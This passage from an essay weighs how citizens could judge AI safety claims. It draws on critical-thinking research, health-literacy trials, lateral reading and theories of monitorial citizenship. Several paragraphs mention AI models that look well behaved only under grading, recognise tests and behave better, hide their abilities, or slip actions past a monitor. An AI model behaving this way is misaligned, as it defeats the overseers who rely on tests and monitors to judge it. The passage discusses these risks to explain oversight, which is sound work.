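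The premise about standards is partly true. In the encyclopedia's example, solving a differential equation and deciding whether a painting is a genuine Picasso call for very different principles. But some principles apply in every field, such as not confusing a necessary condition with a sufficient one. A person needs no computer science to see that passing safety tests may be necessary for an AI model to be safe without being sufficient.

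Siegel defends the general view but accepts much of what McPeck wrote about fields. In *Educating Reason*, Siegel (1985) argues that people learn to weigh reasons by entering traditions such as science and history, each with its own standards. But he also expects critical thinkers to know principles of logic and method that belong to no subject, as Matthews (1992) explains in *Educating Reason*, a review of Siegel's later book of the same name. Siegel warns that if no standards applied across subjects, a reason could be good only for people who already shared a framework. That would make oversight harder, because a company's engineers could dismiss any outside criticism as coming from people who do not share their standards.

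In his 1989 article, Ennis objected that the position's key terms, "domain", "field" and "subject", are too vague. It is hard to say, for example, which field Anthropic's AI risk report belongs to. Paul had made a similar point about alcoholism, which is at once a disease, a crime, a moral failing and a cultural pattern. McPeck replied that the field depends on the question, so how common alcoholism is belongs to sociology and whether it is wrong belongs to ethics. His method works quite well on the risk report. Whether a model can hide its behaviour is a technical question, whether staff would notice and speak up is an organisational one, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a moral and political one.

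But someone still has to put the answers together. McPeck compared a rational person to a crab, which uses different limbs for different jobs and often several for one job. The comparison supports Paul's view better than McPeck's, because a crab also needs something to coordinate its limbs. Paul holds that putting the answers together is the most important thinking citizens do, and that they lose their independence if they leave it to specialists.

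McPeck's premise that critical thinking requires real understanding of the subject has held up best, and his critics accept it, but his conclusion does not follow from it. Davies (2006), in *An 'infusion' approach to critical thinking*, argues that fields can have their own rules while general skills also exist, so there is no need to choose between the two.

As evidence, Davies cites an experiment by Tom Solon with three classes of about thirty college students each. One class took 40 hours of general critical thinking, with more than 80 hours of homework. A psychology class got ten hours of the same material, and a rhetoric class got none. Afterwards the classes averaged 30.3, 26.9 and 23.3 marks respectively on the Cornell test. This result is hard to explain if there is no general skill to teach. But the general course had four times as much class time as the psychology version, so the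 result is weak evidence about which approach teaches more per hour. Davies also reprints earlier marks of about 44 for all three classes, but these probably come from a different test, because otherwise every class got much worse.

### Three claims that people run together

Much of the dispute is confusing because people who say that critical thinking "depends on knowledge" may mean any of three things.

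McPeck claimed that general thinking skills do not exist. His follow-up article, *The Evaluation of Critical Thinking Programs*, compares a general ability to reason with being "generally speedy": people can be quick at running, typing or changing a car's exhaust, but no single skill of speed lies behind all three. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a skill can be fairly general without being universal. Physical fitness, for example, helps with running, swimming and cycling even if it does nothing for typing. McPeck also made a possible exception for general intelligence, which is a large exception.

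Ennis replied that the question should now be tested by experiment. McPeck disagreed because the two had no shared account of what critical thinking is or what would count as evidence of it, and because he thought tests such as the Watson-Glaser had little to do with it. On that view, the gains that the Abrami team found on such tests are not evidence against his claim. But in the same article he quotes several psychologists who had looked for a general reasoning ability and failed to find one. If their results count as evidence for his claim, contrary results should count as evidence against it.

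General courses could be useful even if McPeck were right. Adler (1991), in *Critical Thinking, A Deflated Defense*, grants that thinking is not a single skill but says that a course needs only to leave students significantly better off, for instance as citizens. It could do so by teaching a dozen separate things, such as how to spot a vague term or a biased sample. Adler adds that the gain must outweigh whatever students would have learned in the same hours, a condition that enthusiasts tend to forget.

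Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that general thinking skills exist but achieve little without knowledge of the subject. A person may understand how scientists test a hypothesis, for example, and still be unable to think of a plausible one. The University of Idaho's *The Viability of General Critical Thinking Instruction*, an appendix to a handbook for teachers, defends general courses by comparing them to a golf practice tee, where beginners learn a swing that works on any course. But golfers also need to know the course they are playing, and students likewise need to know the subject they are thinking about.

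General thinking skills exist, but schools struggle to teach people to use them in new settings. This is a psychological claim that only experiments on transfer can settle.

The three claims lead to different policies. Someone who believes that general thinking skills do not exist would scrap critical thinking courses. Someone who believes that the skills exist but depend on knowledge of the subject would keep the courses and also teach people about AI. If the problem is getting people to use what they have learned, any remedy would be years of practice on varied problems.

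### What knowledge does for a reader

In a 2007 article reprinted in Reading Rockets' *Critical Thinking*, Daniel Willingham, a cognitive psychologist at the University of Virginia, asked whether schools can teach critical thinking and answered "not really". He argued that the process of thinking is bound up with what people are thinking about. Pupils can learn that they ought to look at an issue from several sides, but if they know little about the issue they will not know what the sides are. Willingham was a little more hopeful in *How to teach critical thinking*, a 2019 paper for the education department of New South Wales. He found plenty of evidence that teaching specific thinking skills explicitly works, and mixed evidence on whether students carry them over to other problems.

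Psychologists have known for decades how much understanding depends on knowledge. In 1972 John Bransford and Marcia Johnson had students listen to a paragraph about sorting things into groups and not doing too many at once. Students who were told beforehand that the topic was washing clothes recalled an average of 5.8 of the paragraph's 18 ideas. Those who were never told recalled 2.8, and those told only afterwards recalled 2.7. All of them presumably knew how to wash clothes, but that knowledge helped only if they could use it while they listened. This suggests that a news story should explain what kind of test a company ran before it reports the result.

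In 1988 Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie divided 64 American seventh- and eighth-graders into four groups of 16 by reading ability and knowledge of baseball. Each pupil read an account of half an inning, acted it out with figures, retold it, and later summarised it. Pupils who knew baseball did better on every measure, and the weak readers among them outperformed strong readers who did not know the game. A fluent reader who knows nothing about AI is in much the same position as those strong readers when reading METR's review.

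Both experiments measured understanding and memory, but a person can understand a bad argument and still accept it. Other studies that Willingham describes test reasoning more directly. In one, students had to work out how a treasure hunter without a map could find the way back out of a cave. About 75 per cent of American students thought of leaving a trail of sand, against 25 per cent of Chinese students. The experimenters suggested that the Americans did better because they had grown up with Hansel and Gretel. On a puzzle based on a Chinese folk tale, the Chinese students did better. In another study, eighth-graders designed better experiments about keeping imaginary creatures alive than about how fast swimming pools cool, apparently because they had a better idea of what might matter to a living thing.

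None of these experiments was about AI or public policy. Judging by their results, a citizen with no background knowledge will very likely misread a claim about AI. The experiments do not show how much knowledge is enough, or that people who have it will judge well.

### Willingham's teaching plan

In *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (*American Educator*, 2020), Willingham proposes four steps for teaching specific thinking skills within subjects, because nobody has a proven way to teach general ones directly.

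Teachers begin by deciding which tasks show critical thinking in their subject. In history, one such task is interpreting a document by considering who wrote it, for whom and why. They then decide what pupils must know for the task, because a general's 1779 letter asking George Washington for supplies means little to someone who knows nothing about the Revolutionary War. Next they put the knowledge and skills in a sensible order. Finally, they choose which skills to come back to each year. Within three years, pupils forget about half of what they learned in half a school year, so Willingham recommends at least three to five years of practice for anything they should retain.

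Willingham's plan could be adapted to AI, though he did not write it with AI in mind. The task might be to read a company's safety claim and say what evidence would show it to be false. The knowledge would include how companies train and test their models, and pupils could practise on claims about medicines and cars before moving on to AI. The plan suits schools much better than it suits adults, who are the people voting now but do not have three to five years of lessons ahead of them. It also takes time from other subjects, so a school applying Adler's condition would have to ask what it was giving up.

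### What a citizen would need to know about Anthropic and METR

People who hold the knowledge view would say that a citizen can't judge the exchange between Anthropic and METR without knowing something about training, testing and conflicts of interest.

Developers adjust a model until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line as programmers write ordinary software. The score can reflect only what the graders can check, so a model that behaves well and one that has learned to look well behaved may get the same score. Someone who thinks an engineer could read the code and find the bad instruction will not see why Anthropic has to argue at such length that its models are not hiding anything.

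Knowledge of testing matters even more. Evaluators can check whether a model is good at evading Anthropic's monitoring by asking it to get something past a monitor and counting how often it succeeds. If it succeeds, it has the ability, but if it fails, it may lack the ability, the evaluators may have asked in the wrong way, or the model may not have been trying. A reader who knows this will see that Anthropic's admission about its models recognising tests is serious, while other readers will probably take it for routine modesty.

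Of the three, conflicts of interest are the easiest to reconcile with the general-skill view. Willingham himself lists them among the few things that make an argument suspect in any field. But a citizen needs facts to apply this rule. They have to find out about Anthropic's veto over the review, and it would help to know how much an evaluator loses if a company stops granting access to its models and internal reports.

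None of this requires mathematics, and a good teacher could probably explain the outline in a few lessons. That would be a real gain, because citizens could then follow the disagreement, but they still could not settle it. Even METR's reviewers, who know far more than any school could teach, offered only a best guess.

### What people know now

Many people don't know even roughly how an AI chatbot works. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank in the United States, surveyed American adults on what happens when someone asks ChatGPT a question. Forty-five per cent thought that it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21 per cent that it follows a script of prewritten responses. Only 28 per cent chose the intended answer, that it predicts words from patterns it has learned.

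The other large surveys of 2025 mostly recorded what people said about themselves. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About half said they knew little about AI, and about three in five had no training in it. The Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries, and in the typical country about a third of adults had heard or read a lot about AI. These answers are at best a rough guide to what people know, since people who know little about a subject often do not realise how little. The ChatGPT question is more informative, although it is a single multiple-choice item. None of the three surveys measured what people know about how companies test their models, which is the knowledge needed in the Anthropic example.

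People can use a tool every day without learning how it works, as most drivers do with their cars. Using AI more will therefore not close the gap without some teaching.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

Facts about AI go out of date quickly, including the answer to the poll question. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, "it looks up the answer" was wrong. Many chatbots now search the web before they reply, so people who gave that answer in 2025 were less wrong than the scoring implies. Outdated knowledge can also do harm. For a while, counting the fingers was a good way to spot an AI-generated photograph, but someone who still relies on it will feel sure that a fake with five fingers on each hand is real. Under Willingham's plan, pupils would practise for three to five years, and much of what they learned about particular systems in the first year would be false by the last.

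Defenders of the knowledge view can reply that the most useful knowledge lasts longer. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Anyone who knows this story can compare it to an AI system that behaves better when it recognises a test. The agencies that gave high ratings to risky mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis were paid by the banks that issued them, a useful precedent when a company chooses its own evaluator. If the explanation of the cave experiment is right, stories like these could help people in the way Hansel and Gretel helped the American students, but nobody seems to have tested this with claims about AI.

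The reply is good, but it brings the two views closer together. Knowing that tests can mislead and that it matters who pays for them helps people judge cars, medicines, banks and AI, so it is very like the general knowledge that Ennis wants schools to teach. Ennis would have little reason to object, since by 2013 he was recommending both a separate course and critical thinking within each subject. The remaining disagreement is mostly about method. Willingham's research gives good grounds for teaching the principle through many real cases rather than as a rule to memorise.

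Lasting knowledge about AI can prompt a citizen to ask whether the risk from Anthropic's models is low because the safeguards work or because the models are weak. Answering that question requires knowing what this year's models can do, and nearly everyone, including people who studied AI at school, has to rely on others for that.

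## The view that a few specific checking habits are enough

Some educators think citizens need little more than a short list of checking habits, such as asking what a claim rests on or looking up who is behind a source. They want people to use these habits until they become routine, as checking the mirror is for drivers. They don't hope to make people good at reasoning in general or ask everyone to study how AI works. Someone who cannot judge what this year's models can do may still notice that a claim about them has little evidence behind it, or that the website making it belongs to the company selling them.

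One practical attraction of this view is that checking habits take little time to teach. Most courses in them last a few hours, whereas Willingham recommends three to five years of practice for anything pupils should retain. Researchers can also specify a habit in advance and test whether people have acquired it, which is hard to do with "critical thinking" in general.

### Nine ideas in ten lessons

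The largest test of the approach took place in 2022 in ordinary secondary schools in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda. A project called Informed Health Choices designed lessons to help teenagers judge claims about treatments, for example that a herb cures coughs. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) pooled the results of three cluster-randomised trials, which randomly assigned whole schools either to receive training or to carry on as usual. The trials involved 244 schools and 11,344 pupils, who were nearly 16 on average. In the half of schools assigned to training, one teacher attended a workshop of two or three days and then taught a class ten lessons, each planned for 40 minutes.

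The lessons covered nine ideas. Chesire and colleagues say most of the project's ideas also apply outside health, though the trials tested only health claims. The questions about AI in the right-hand column are illustrations.

| Idea in the lessons | A similar question about an AI system |
|---|---|
| Do not assume that treatments are safe | Has anyone looked for harm, or only for benefits? |
| Do not assume large, dramatic effects | Is it plausible that the system halved complaints? |
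| Do not assume that comparisons are unnecessary | What would have happened without the system? |
| Personal experience alone is not enough | Does "it has always worked for me" tell us about anyone else? |
| New or impressive technology is not always better | Is the new model safer, or only newer? |
| Wide use does not prove that something helps or is safe | Do millions of users show anything except popularity? |
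| The people compared should be similar | Did the same sort of people apply before and after the change? |
| Be cautious of small studies | How many cases did the testers try? |
| Weigh benefits and savings against harms and costs | Who gains from the system, and who bears the risk? |

At the end of term, pupils took a test with 18 multiple-choice questions, two on each idea. The pass mark was nine correct answers, which a pupil guessing every answer would reach about 11 per cent of the time. Among trained pupils, 58.1 per cent passed, compared with 25.7 per cent in the other schools. A year later, the figures were 52.6 and 28.7 per cent.

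Few other trials of critical thinking lessons have followed pupils for so long, and the result is encouraging. Chesire and colleagues put retention at 88 per cent, comparing trained pupils with their own earlier results and allowing for guessing. The loss was larger relative to untrained pupils: after adjustment for differences between schools, the gap in pass rates shrank by almost a quarter, from 33.3 to 25.6 percentage points.

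After a year, the average trained pupil got about two more questions right than the average untrained one. That is an effect of roughly 0.6 standard deviations, twice the 0.30 that the Abrami team found for general critical thinking skills. But the 0.30 comes from standardised tests, while one team designed these lessons, wrote the test and ran the trials. A fairer comparison is with the 0.57 that the Abrami team found for critical thinking within the subject taught.

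A pass also shows only basic understanding. The researchers set mastery at 14 out of 18, which only 15.5 per cent of trained pupils reached after a year, against 2.4 per cent of the others. Nearly half of the trained pupils did not pass. Pupils did best on the idea that new or impressive technology is not always better, with 61 per cent of trained pupils answering both questions on it correctly. The training made the least difference, six percentage points, to the idea that people should not assume treatments are safe, which is probably the idea an overseer of AI needs most.

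Chesire and colleagues probably made an error in reporting that pupils retained only about half of what they had learned about dramatic effects. In their data, 1,270 of 4,324 pupils (29.4 per cent) answered both questions on that idea correctly after a year, but they calculated retention from 21.3 per cent. The correct percentage gives retention of about 89 per cent, in line with the other eight ideas.

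Teachers gained more than their pupils did. After a year, 73 per cent of the trained teachers showed mastery, compared with 12.5 per cent of teachers in the other schools. The trained teachers had attended the workshop and then explained each idea to a class, which is a demanding way to learn. Most also had university degrees. Still, the result suggests that educated adults can learn these ideas quickly and retain them.

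About 27 per cent of the pupils did not take the second test, and it seems most of them had changed schools or dropped out. Two researchers who had not worked on the trials therefore lowered their rating of the evidence from high to moderate certainty. Even on pessimistic assumptions about the missing pupils, the trained group's average score was 11 percentage points higher.

### What pupils did with claims they met in daily life

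In a multiple-choice test, pupils know there is a claim to judge, but in daily life they have to notice it themselves. To get closer to those conditions, the researchers picked ten pupils at random from each school a year after the lessons and asked them to recall a health claim from the past week. The pupils had to identify the recommended action, its promised effect and the basis for the claim, and say whether that basis was reliable.

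Among pupils who had correctly identified the basis of their claim, 61.6 per cent of those with training judged the reliability correctly, against 41.8 per cent of those without. The researchers had dropped all other pupils at an earlier step.

| Pupils who | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| took part in the diary exercise | 1,234 | 1,251 |
| correctly named the action and the promised effect | 754 | 697 |
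| also identified what the claim was based on | 462 | 370 |
| also judged its reliability correctly | 285 | 155 |

Schools were randomly assigned to receive the lessons, but the 61.6 and 41.8 per cent figures cover only pupils who completed the first steps, and those two groups may differ in more than their training. It is safer to count everyone who started. By that count, 23 per cent of trained pupils and 12 per cent of untrained pupils reached a correct judgement. Training nearly doubled the success rate, but more than three-quarters of trained pupils still failed, many of them before the lessons on reliability could help.

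The pupils also said whether they would follow the advice, and why. The two groups hardly differed. Of the trained pupils, 42 per cent gave the reliability of the claim as a reason, against 34 per cent of the others. Most pupils relied on personal experience (84 per cent of the trained pupils and 90 per cent of the others), although one of the nine ideas is that personal experience is not enough. None of these differences was statistically significant, but most favoured the trained pupils, so the lessons may have had a small effect that a larger sample would have detected.

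People who learn to judge claims better will not make better decisions if they still act on the same grounds as before. Personal experience is likely to have a strong influence on decisions about AI, because many people use chatbots every day and find them helpful. That experience is a reasonable guide to whether a chatbot writes good emails, but it is almost no help in judging whether a company could detect a model that hid its abilities.

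### Harms that researchers seldom look for

Teaching people to question claims can also do harm. *Do studies of interventions to improve laypeople's critical thinking about health choices* (Oxman, Cusack and colleagues, 2026) examined 35 reports on such training and found only one that assessed a possible adverse effect. The East African team asked about harms at the one-year follow-up, but only in schools that had the lessons, so nobody knows how many of the problems would have arisen without them.

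Half of the trained teachers had seen pupils relying on the false claims that the lessons used as examples. Oxman, Chesire and colleagues (2025) interviewed pupils, teachers and parents for *Participants’ experiences of potential adverse effects of an intervention*. One pupil remembered the example about toothpaste and pimples as advice, tried it, and found that it did not work. Another believed after the lessons that flour or egg yolk heals burns. Some pupils learned the opposite of what was taught, and thought that a remedy was worth using if enough people recommended it. A class that studies a fabricated story about a chatbot may likewise remember the story and forget that it was false.

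The lessons also led to quarrels. About 82 per cent of trained pupils said the lessons had led them to challenge their parents or other adults at home, and 77 per cent said they had challenged a teacher. One pupil who refused her mother's traditional herbs said that her mother sometimes beat her. Other pupils worried that they might refuse a medicine that would have helped them. One described "overthinking everything", even whether to pick up a spoon.

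Most of these harms look manageable, and democratic oversight needs citizens who challenge authority. But teachers who want pupils to question adults should also show them how to do it without starting a fight.

### Leaving the page to check the source

The East African lessons teach habits for checking claims, while lateral reading is a habit for checking sources. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), who coined the name in *Lateral Reading*, watched 45 people evaluate unfamiliar websites: historians with doctorates, Stanford undergraduates and professional fact-checkers. The historians and students tended to stay on a page and study it closely, and smart design and official-sounding names often fooled them. The fact-checkers barely read the page before opening new browser tabs to look up the organisation behind it, and they reached better conclusions in less time.

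Andrews (2022) gives the example of the International Life Sciences Institute in his report on the Stanford group's work, *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*. The institute describes itself as a non-profit organisation that provides science to improve health. Its website gives a reader little cause for suspicion, but a few seconds of searching shows that large food companies back it and that it has long opposed regulation.

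Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, tested whether teenagers could learn to read laterally. Teachers in an American city gave 271 high school students six lessons over three months, as part of a compulsory government course, while 228 similar students had their normal lessons. The trained students improved significantly more. According to Andrews, their scores doubled, but only to half of the available points. The final test came at the end of the semester, so the result is weak evidence about whether the habits last. Google's charitable arm funded the study.

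Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, pooled 64 experiments on training people to judge sources, with 17,120 participants. The average effect was $g = 0.42$. Lateral reading had the largest average effect, at 0.55, while three older approaches, including teaching pupils to analyse documents as historians do, averaged between 0.35 and 0.42. The advantage of lateral reading is uncertain because it comes from only 14 studies and was significant only at the lenient 10 per cent threshold that Fendt and colleagues had chosen.

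Three other results from the analysis should lower expectations.

People improved more at the search procedure (an effect of 0.51) than at telling credible sources from unreliable ones (0.29), which is the skill that matters for oversight.

Results also varied widely. Fendt and colleagues calculated that the true effect of a new, similar programme could plausibly lie between $-0.33$ and $1.17$. If such effects follow a bell curve, about one programme in eight would leave people worse at judging sources than the comparison group.

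Finally, the average is probably too high. Fendt and colleagues conclude that publication bias is unlikely, although one of their methods lowered the average to 0.36. Another of their checks points to a bigger problem. Based on the strength of the significant results, it estimates that 16 per cent of all the tests researchers ran should have come out significant, with a plausible range of 6 to 32, but 51 per cent of the reported results were significant. The simplest explanation is that many non-significant results went unreported.

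Only five of the 64 studies took place outside schools and universities. In *Effectiveness of training actions aimed at improving critical thinking*, Marcos-Vílchez, Muñiz-Velázquez and colleagues (2025) searched 12 databases for studies of courses that train adults to think critically about misinformation. They found 17 studies, mostly of university students, and only seven fully met their criteria. The findings were too mixed for a clear conclusion.

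### When searching makes things worse

Lateral reading depends on the internet offering better information than the page the reader has left. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this in five experiments with American adults, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. They showed participants popular news articles, some of them false, and encouraged some participants to search online before judging the articles. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles to establish which were true.

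In the first four experiments, searching made people about 18 to 22 per cent more likely to believe the false articles. In the second, people rated an article, searched, and rated it again. Of those who had correctly rated a false article false, 17.6 per cent now rated it true, while only 5.8 per cent of those who had been fooled corrected their rating. The effect was much the same three to six months after publication, when there had been time for fact-checks to appear.

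In their fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues recorded the search results people saw. The harm occurred mainly among people who saw low-quality results. These people had run into what researchers call a data void, a topic on which a search engine finds few reliable pages. False stories often use distinctive phrases, and unreliable sites copy one another, so someone who searches for such a phrase finds several sites that seem to confirm the story.

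Not every study finds that searching online does harm. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, a study with 104 participants, found that people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching online. This may be because reliable pages about the pandemic were easier to find than reliable pages about obscure false stories. Aslett and colleagues did find that searching had a harmful effect for false articles about COVID-19, but they studied those articles within 72 hours of publication.

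Defenders of lateral reading can fairly say that the people in these experiments were advised to search but not taught how. Students in the Stanford lessons learn to scan a page of results before clicking and to ignore low-quality sites. But recognising a low-quality site takes knowledge, as the previous view would predict. Fendt and colleagues accept that lateral reading, though quick for experienced users, requires extensive knowledge and search skills that many citizens lack.

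A habit also has to outlast the lesson. Nygren and Efimova (2025), in *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, followed 459 students at a Swedish school. Some attended a fact-checking workshop of about half an hour and then a class discussion. More than three months later, they were no better at telling true from false posts than students who had not attended, apart from a hint of improvement on one post. Only 13 per cent of those who attended used a search engine or any other tool while judging the posts, although they knew how to check and nothing stopped them. That share was almost the same as before the workshop and as in the control group.

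This result is weaker than it looks. The researchers planned for 1,000 students but got fewer than half that number, so they could have missed a modest effect, and they measured fact-checking with only two posts. The trial also didn't test longer courses. In the Fendt analysis, each extra 100 minutes of lateral reading was associated with an effect about 0.10 larger, though longer programmes probably differ from shorter ones in other ways too.

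### Warning people about manipulation

Inoculation, named by analogy with vaccination, is a third kind of habit training. People see a weakened example of a manipulative technique, with an explanation of how it works, so that they will recognise the real thing later. In the game *Bad News*, players gather followers by spreading disinformation and learn six techniques by using them. Other versions are videos of about 90 seconds, each on a single technique, such as emotional language or the false dichotomy, which presents two options as if there were no others. A Google campaign of such videos reached 21 million people in Germany.

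People who have just watched such a video are better at spotting the technique when a researcher asks them to. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they also spot it unprompted. In four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through a simulated social media feed and watched either the video on emotional language or an unrelated one partway through. The video made almost no difference with real posts, and it also failed with invented posts that used several manipulative techniques. It reduced sharing only in the last experiment, where every post had been written to test people on emotional manipulation, and the reduction was small (0.16 standard deviations).

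There is little evidence on how long inoculation lasts. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* is a meta-analysis of 42 studies with 42,530 participants, but researchers measured the effect immediately in 35 of those studies. In the Swedish school, students who played *Bad News* did no better than the control group at the later test.

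### Better judgement or more doubt

If a course shows people only false claims and they reject more of them afterward, they may have become better at telling true from false, which is called discernment, or they may have started to doubt everything. Many early studies could not distinguish between the two.

Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar operators, separates the two. Let $H$ be the share of false claims that a person rejects and $F$ the share of true claims that the person wrongly rejects. Discernment is then

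$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A person who rejects true and false claims equally often has a $d'$ of zero. A second quantity, the response bias, measures how ready the person is to reject claims of any kind:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

A lower $c$ means more suspicion.

A student might reject 60 per cent of false claims and 20 per cent of true ones before a course, and 75 and 35 per cent afterwards. A test made up only of false claims would show a gain of 15 points. But $d'$ has stayed at about 1.1 while $c$ has dropped from 0.29 to $-0.14$, which means the student has only become more suspicious. If half of all claims are false, the student is right 70 per cent of the time both before and after. If nine in ten are true, accuracy falls from 78 to 66 per cent. The second case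 is closer to ordinary life, since Aslett and colleagues point out that people see far more true than false news online.

This has happened in practice. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* cites recent experiments in which inoculation may have made people more likely to call any statement false. The Swedish study found something similar without any training. Students who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking, which critical thinking courses try to encourage, were more sceptical of both false and true news.

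Some evidence supports habit training. In the 12-country experiment, one of the inoculations made people slightly better at recognising false statements that argued for delaying climate action, with no meaningful effect on how they judged true ones. The gain was tiny (0.11 standard deviations), but it was a gain in telling true statements from false ones. In Sweden, the only post on which the workshop may have helped was a true one, which the students came to trust a little more. In their interviews in East Africa, Oxman and colleagues found no sign that the lessons had caused harmful distrust, though the pupils who worried about refusing useful medicine came close to it.

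The East African diary cannot settle the question, because if most health claims that teenagers hear are unreliable, a pupil who doubted all of them would score well on it. Future trials should give people true and false claims in known proportions and report both $H$ and $F$. According to *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, people's readiness to doubt also depends on what they already believe, which raises the separate problem of political bias.

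Blanket doubt would be particularly damaging to the oversight of AI. If the public dismisses every safety report as propaganda, a company gains nothing by publishing an honest one and has reason to publish as little as the law allows. Disbelieving every warning is no better, because some may be true.

### Which habits fit claims about AI

The nine ideas fit best when somebody uses an AI system on many people and reports the results, as in the example of the council's housing system. They also suit AI systems that screen job applicants, mark exams or read scans. These systems are in effect treatments, and researchers could test them as they test medicines. No trial has yet shown that pupils who learned the ideas with health claims would apply them to claims about AI.

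The ideas are much less useful for judging Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low, because nobody can compare a hundred worlds that contain the models with a hundred that do not. A pupil from the trials who asked for a fair comparison would find none behind either the company's reassurance or its critics' warnings. If the pupil applied the habit strictly, they would distrust both, which would not help them decide what to do.

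Lateral reading works better on that claim because it leads to METR's review. But METR published the review in October, about two months after Anthropic published its report, and until then a lateral reader would have found only commentary.

A search often turns up only copies. When a company announces how its new model did on the company's own tests, news sites may publish dozens of articles that repeat the announcement. Someone who counts pages will think that many sources agree, when there is only one. The habit therefore needs to include tracing each article back to whoever did the testing. If that is always the company, the reasonable conclusion is that nobody outside it has checked the claim, though the claim may still be true.

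People can apply the same habits to what AI systems tell them. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* gives teachers a one-hour lesson in which students use lateral reading to check a chatbot's answers. This is useful, but checking whether a chatbot is right about history is a different task from judging whether its maker has tested it properly.

Inoculation fits speeches and adverts better than reports. A minister who says the country must either build AI without restrictions or fall behind its rivals may be offering a false dichotomy, and a listener who knows the technique can ask about options in between. A risk report contains little emotional language, and if it misleads, it probably does so by omission. Inoculation may also lead people to dismiss accurate warnings about AI, since these may well be frightening and people may have learned to see frightening language as a trick.

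All of these habits work less well when a company withholds the evidence. Assuming that whatever a company hides is bad for it would have worked for the August report, whose missing examples lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. But that rule works badly for METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, where Anthropic had a serious reason for its redactions. A citizen who refused to believe any conclusion without visible evidence would have to reject METR's finding that the pace had roughly doubled, which is among the most important things the public has learned about AI this year. Accepting that finding requires trusting the people who saw the evidence.

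## The view that informed panels and watchdogs should do most of the overseeing

Most public safety already depends on trusting people who have seen the evidence. Hardly anyone tests their own tap water or inspects the dairy that bottles their milk. Officials do it, and everyone else expects to hear if something is wrong. Some people think AI oversight should work the same way. Specialist watchdogs would examine the companies, small groups of briefed citizens would say what the public wants, and everyone else would only have to notice when somebody raises an alarm. Schools would then have much less to achieve, because the few people who need detailed knowledge could learn it when the need arose.

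### Lippmann, Dewey and the citizen who keeps watch

Walter Lippmann, an American journalist, made the classic case against expecting more of the public. In *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925) he argued that democratic theory assumes an "omnicompetent" citizen with a sound opinion on every public question, and that he had never met anyone who came close. He did not think education could produce such citizens, because new problems appear faster than teachers can understand them, let alone explain them to children. He wanted experts to supply officials with facts. The public would step in only when the people directly involved in a dispute could not settle it, and would then support the side that appeared to be following the rules.

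The philosopher John Dewey reviewed both books and replied to them in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He accepted much of the diagnosis but thought that experts cut off from everyone else would develop interests of their own and lose sight of how their decisions affect people. In his example, a shoemaker knows best how to mend a shoe, but the wearer knows best that it pinches and where. Dewey expected citizens to judge what the experts' research meant for their common concerns, not to do the research themselves, and he thought they would learn to do this through better public discussion.

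Lippmann and Dewey are closer than their reputations suggest, and the exchange between Anthropic and METR shows how they differ. Lippmann's citizen would ask whether Anthropic had let METR publish freely, and Dewey's would also want to understand METR's findings well enough to argue about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

In *Changing Concepts of Democracy* (1998), Michael Schudson, an American historian of the press, argues that the informed citizen is a fairly recent ideal. Voters in colonial Virginia, all white men with property, announced their choice aloud, and the candidate they chose treated them to rum punch. In the mid-nineteenth century, party workers handed voters ballots with the names already printed. Voting became a test of information only between about 1880 and 1910, when reformers introduced state-printed ballots, primaries and referendums. Turnout, which had routinely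 been 75 to 80 per cent, fell below 50 per cent in the 1920s, and Schudson partly blames the reforms.

He proposes replacing the informed citizen with a "monitorial" one, who scans the news without studying it and is ready to act when something looks wrong. He compares such citizens to parents at a swimming pool, who look idle but are watching their children. He thinks a society has to divide up the mental work of governing itself, but he does not want people to ignore politics.

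Citizens once managed without much information, but that does not show that they should do so now, and Schudson himself calls the colonial system "just barely a democracy". Keane, in *Some Reflections On The Good Citizen*, criticises him for being deeply ambivalent about what the historical phases are supposed to mean. For AI, the weak point in Schudson's argument is his comparison of citizens to parents watching children at a swimming pool. A parent can see a child in trouble, but a rejected job applicant may not know that software made the decision.

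### Inspections and alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) asked why the US Congress seemed to neglect its duty to supervise federal agencies. They distinguished two ways of supervising. In a "police patrol", legislators examine a sample of an agency's work themselves and look for violations. With "fire alarms", they give citizens and interest groups access to information, the right to challenge decisions and somewhere to complain, and then respond to complaints.

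McCubbins and Schwartz argued that alarms usually serve legislators better than patrols. Patrols mostly examine officials who are doing nothing wrong, and they still miss any violation outside the sample. Alarms direct attention to cases that somebody cares about, and the people who complain put in much of the effort needed to find them. On this account, legislators who seemed to neglect oversight sensibly preferred alarms.

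An alarm is useful only if someone responds to it. Hall and Miler (2008) observe that the rules that let people complain sometimes work only if a legislator intervenes, and that political scientists know much less about what makes individual legislators intervene than about the rules. Congress also does a great deal of routine inspection that no complaint has prompted, so in practice it uses both methods.

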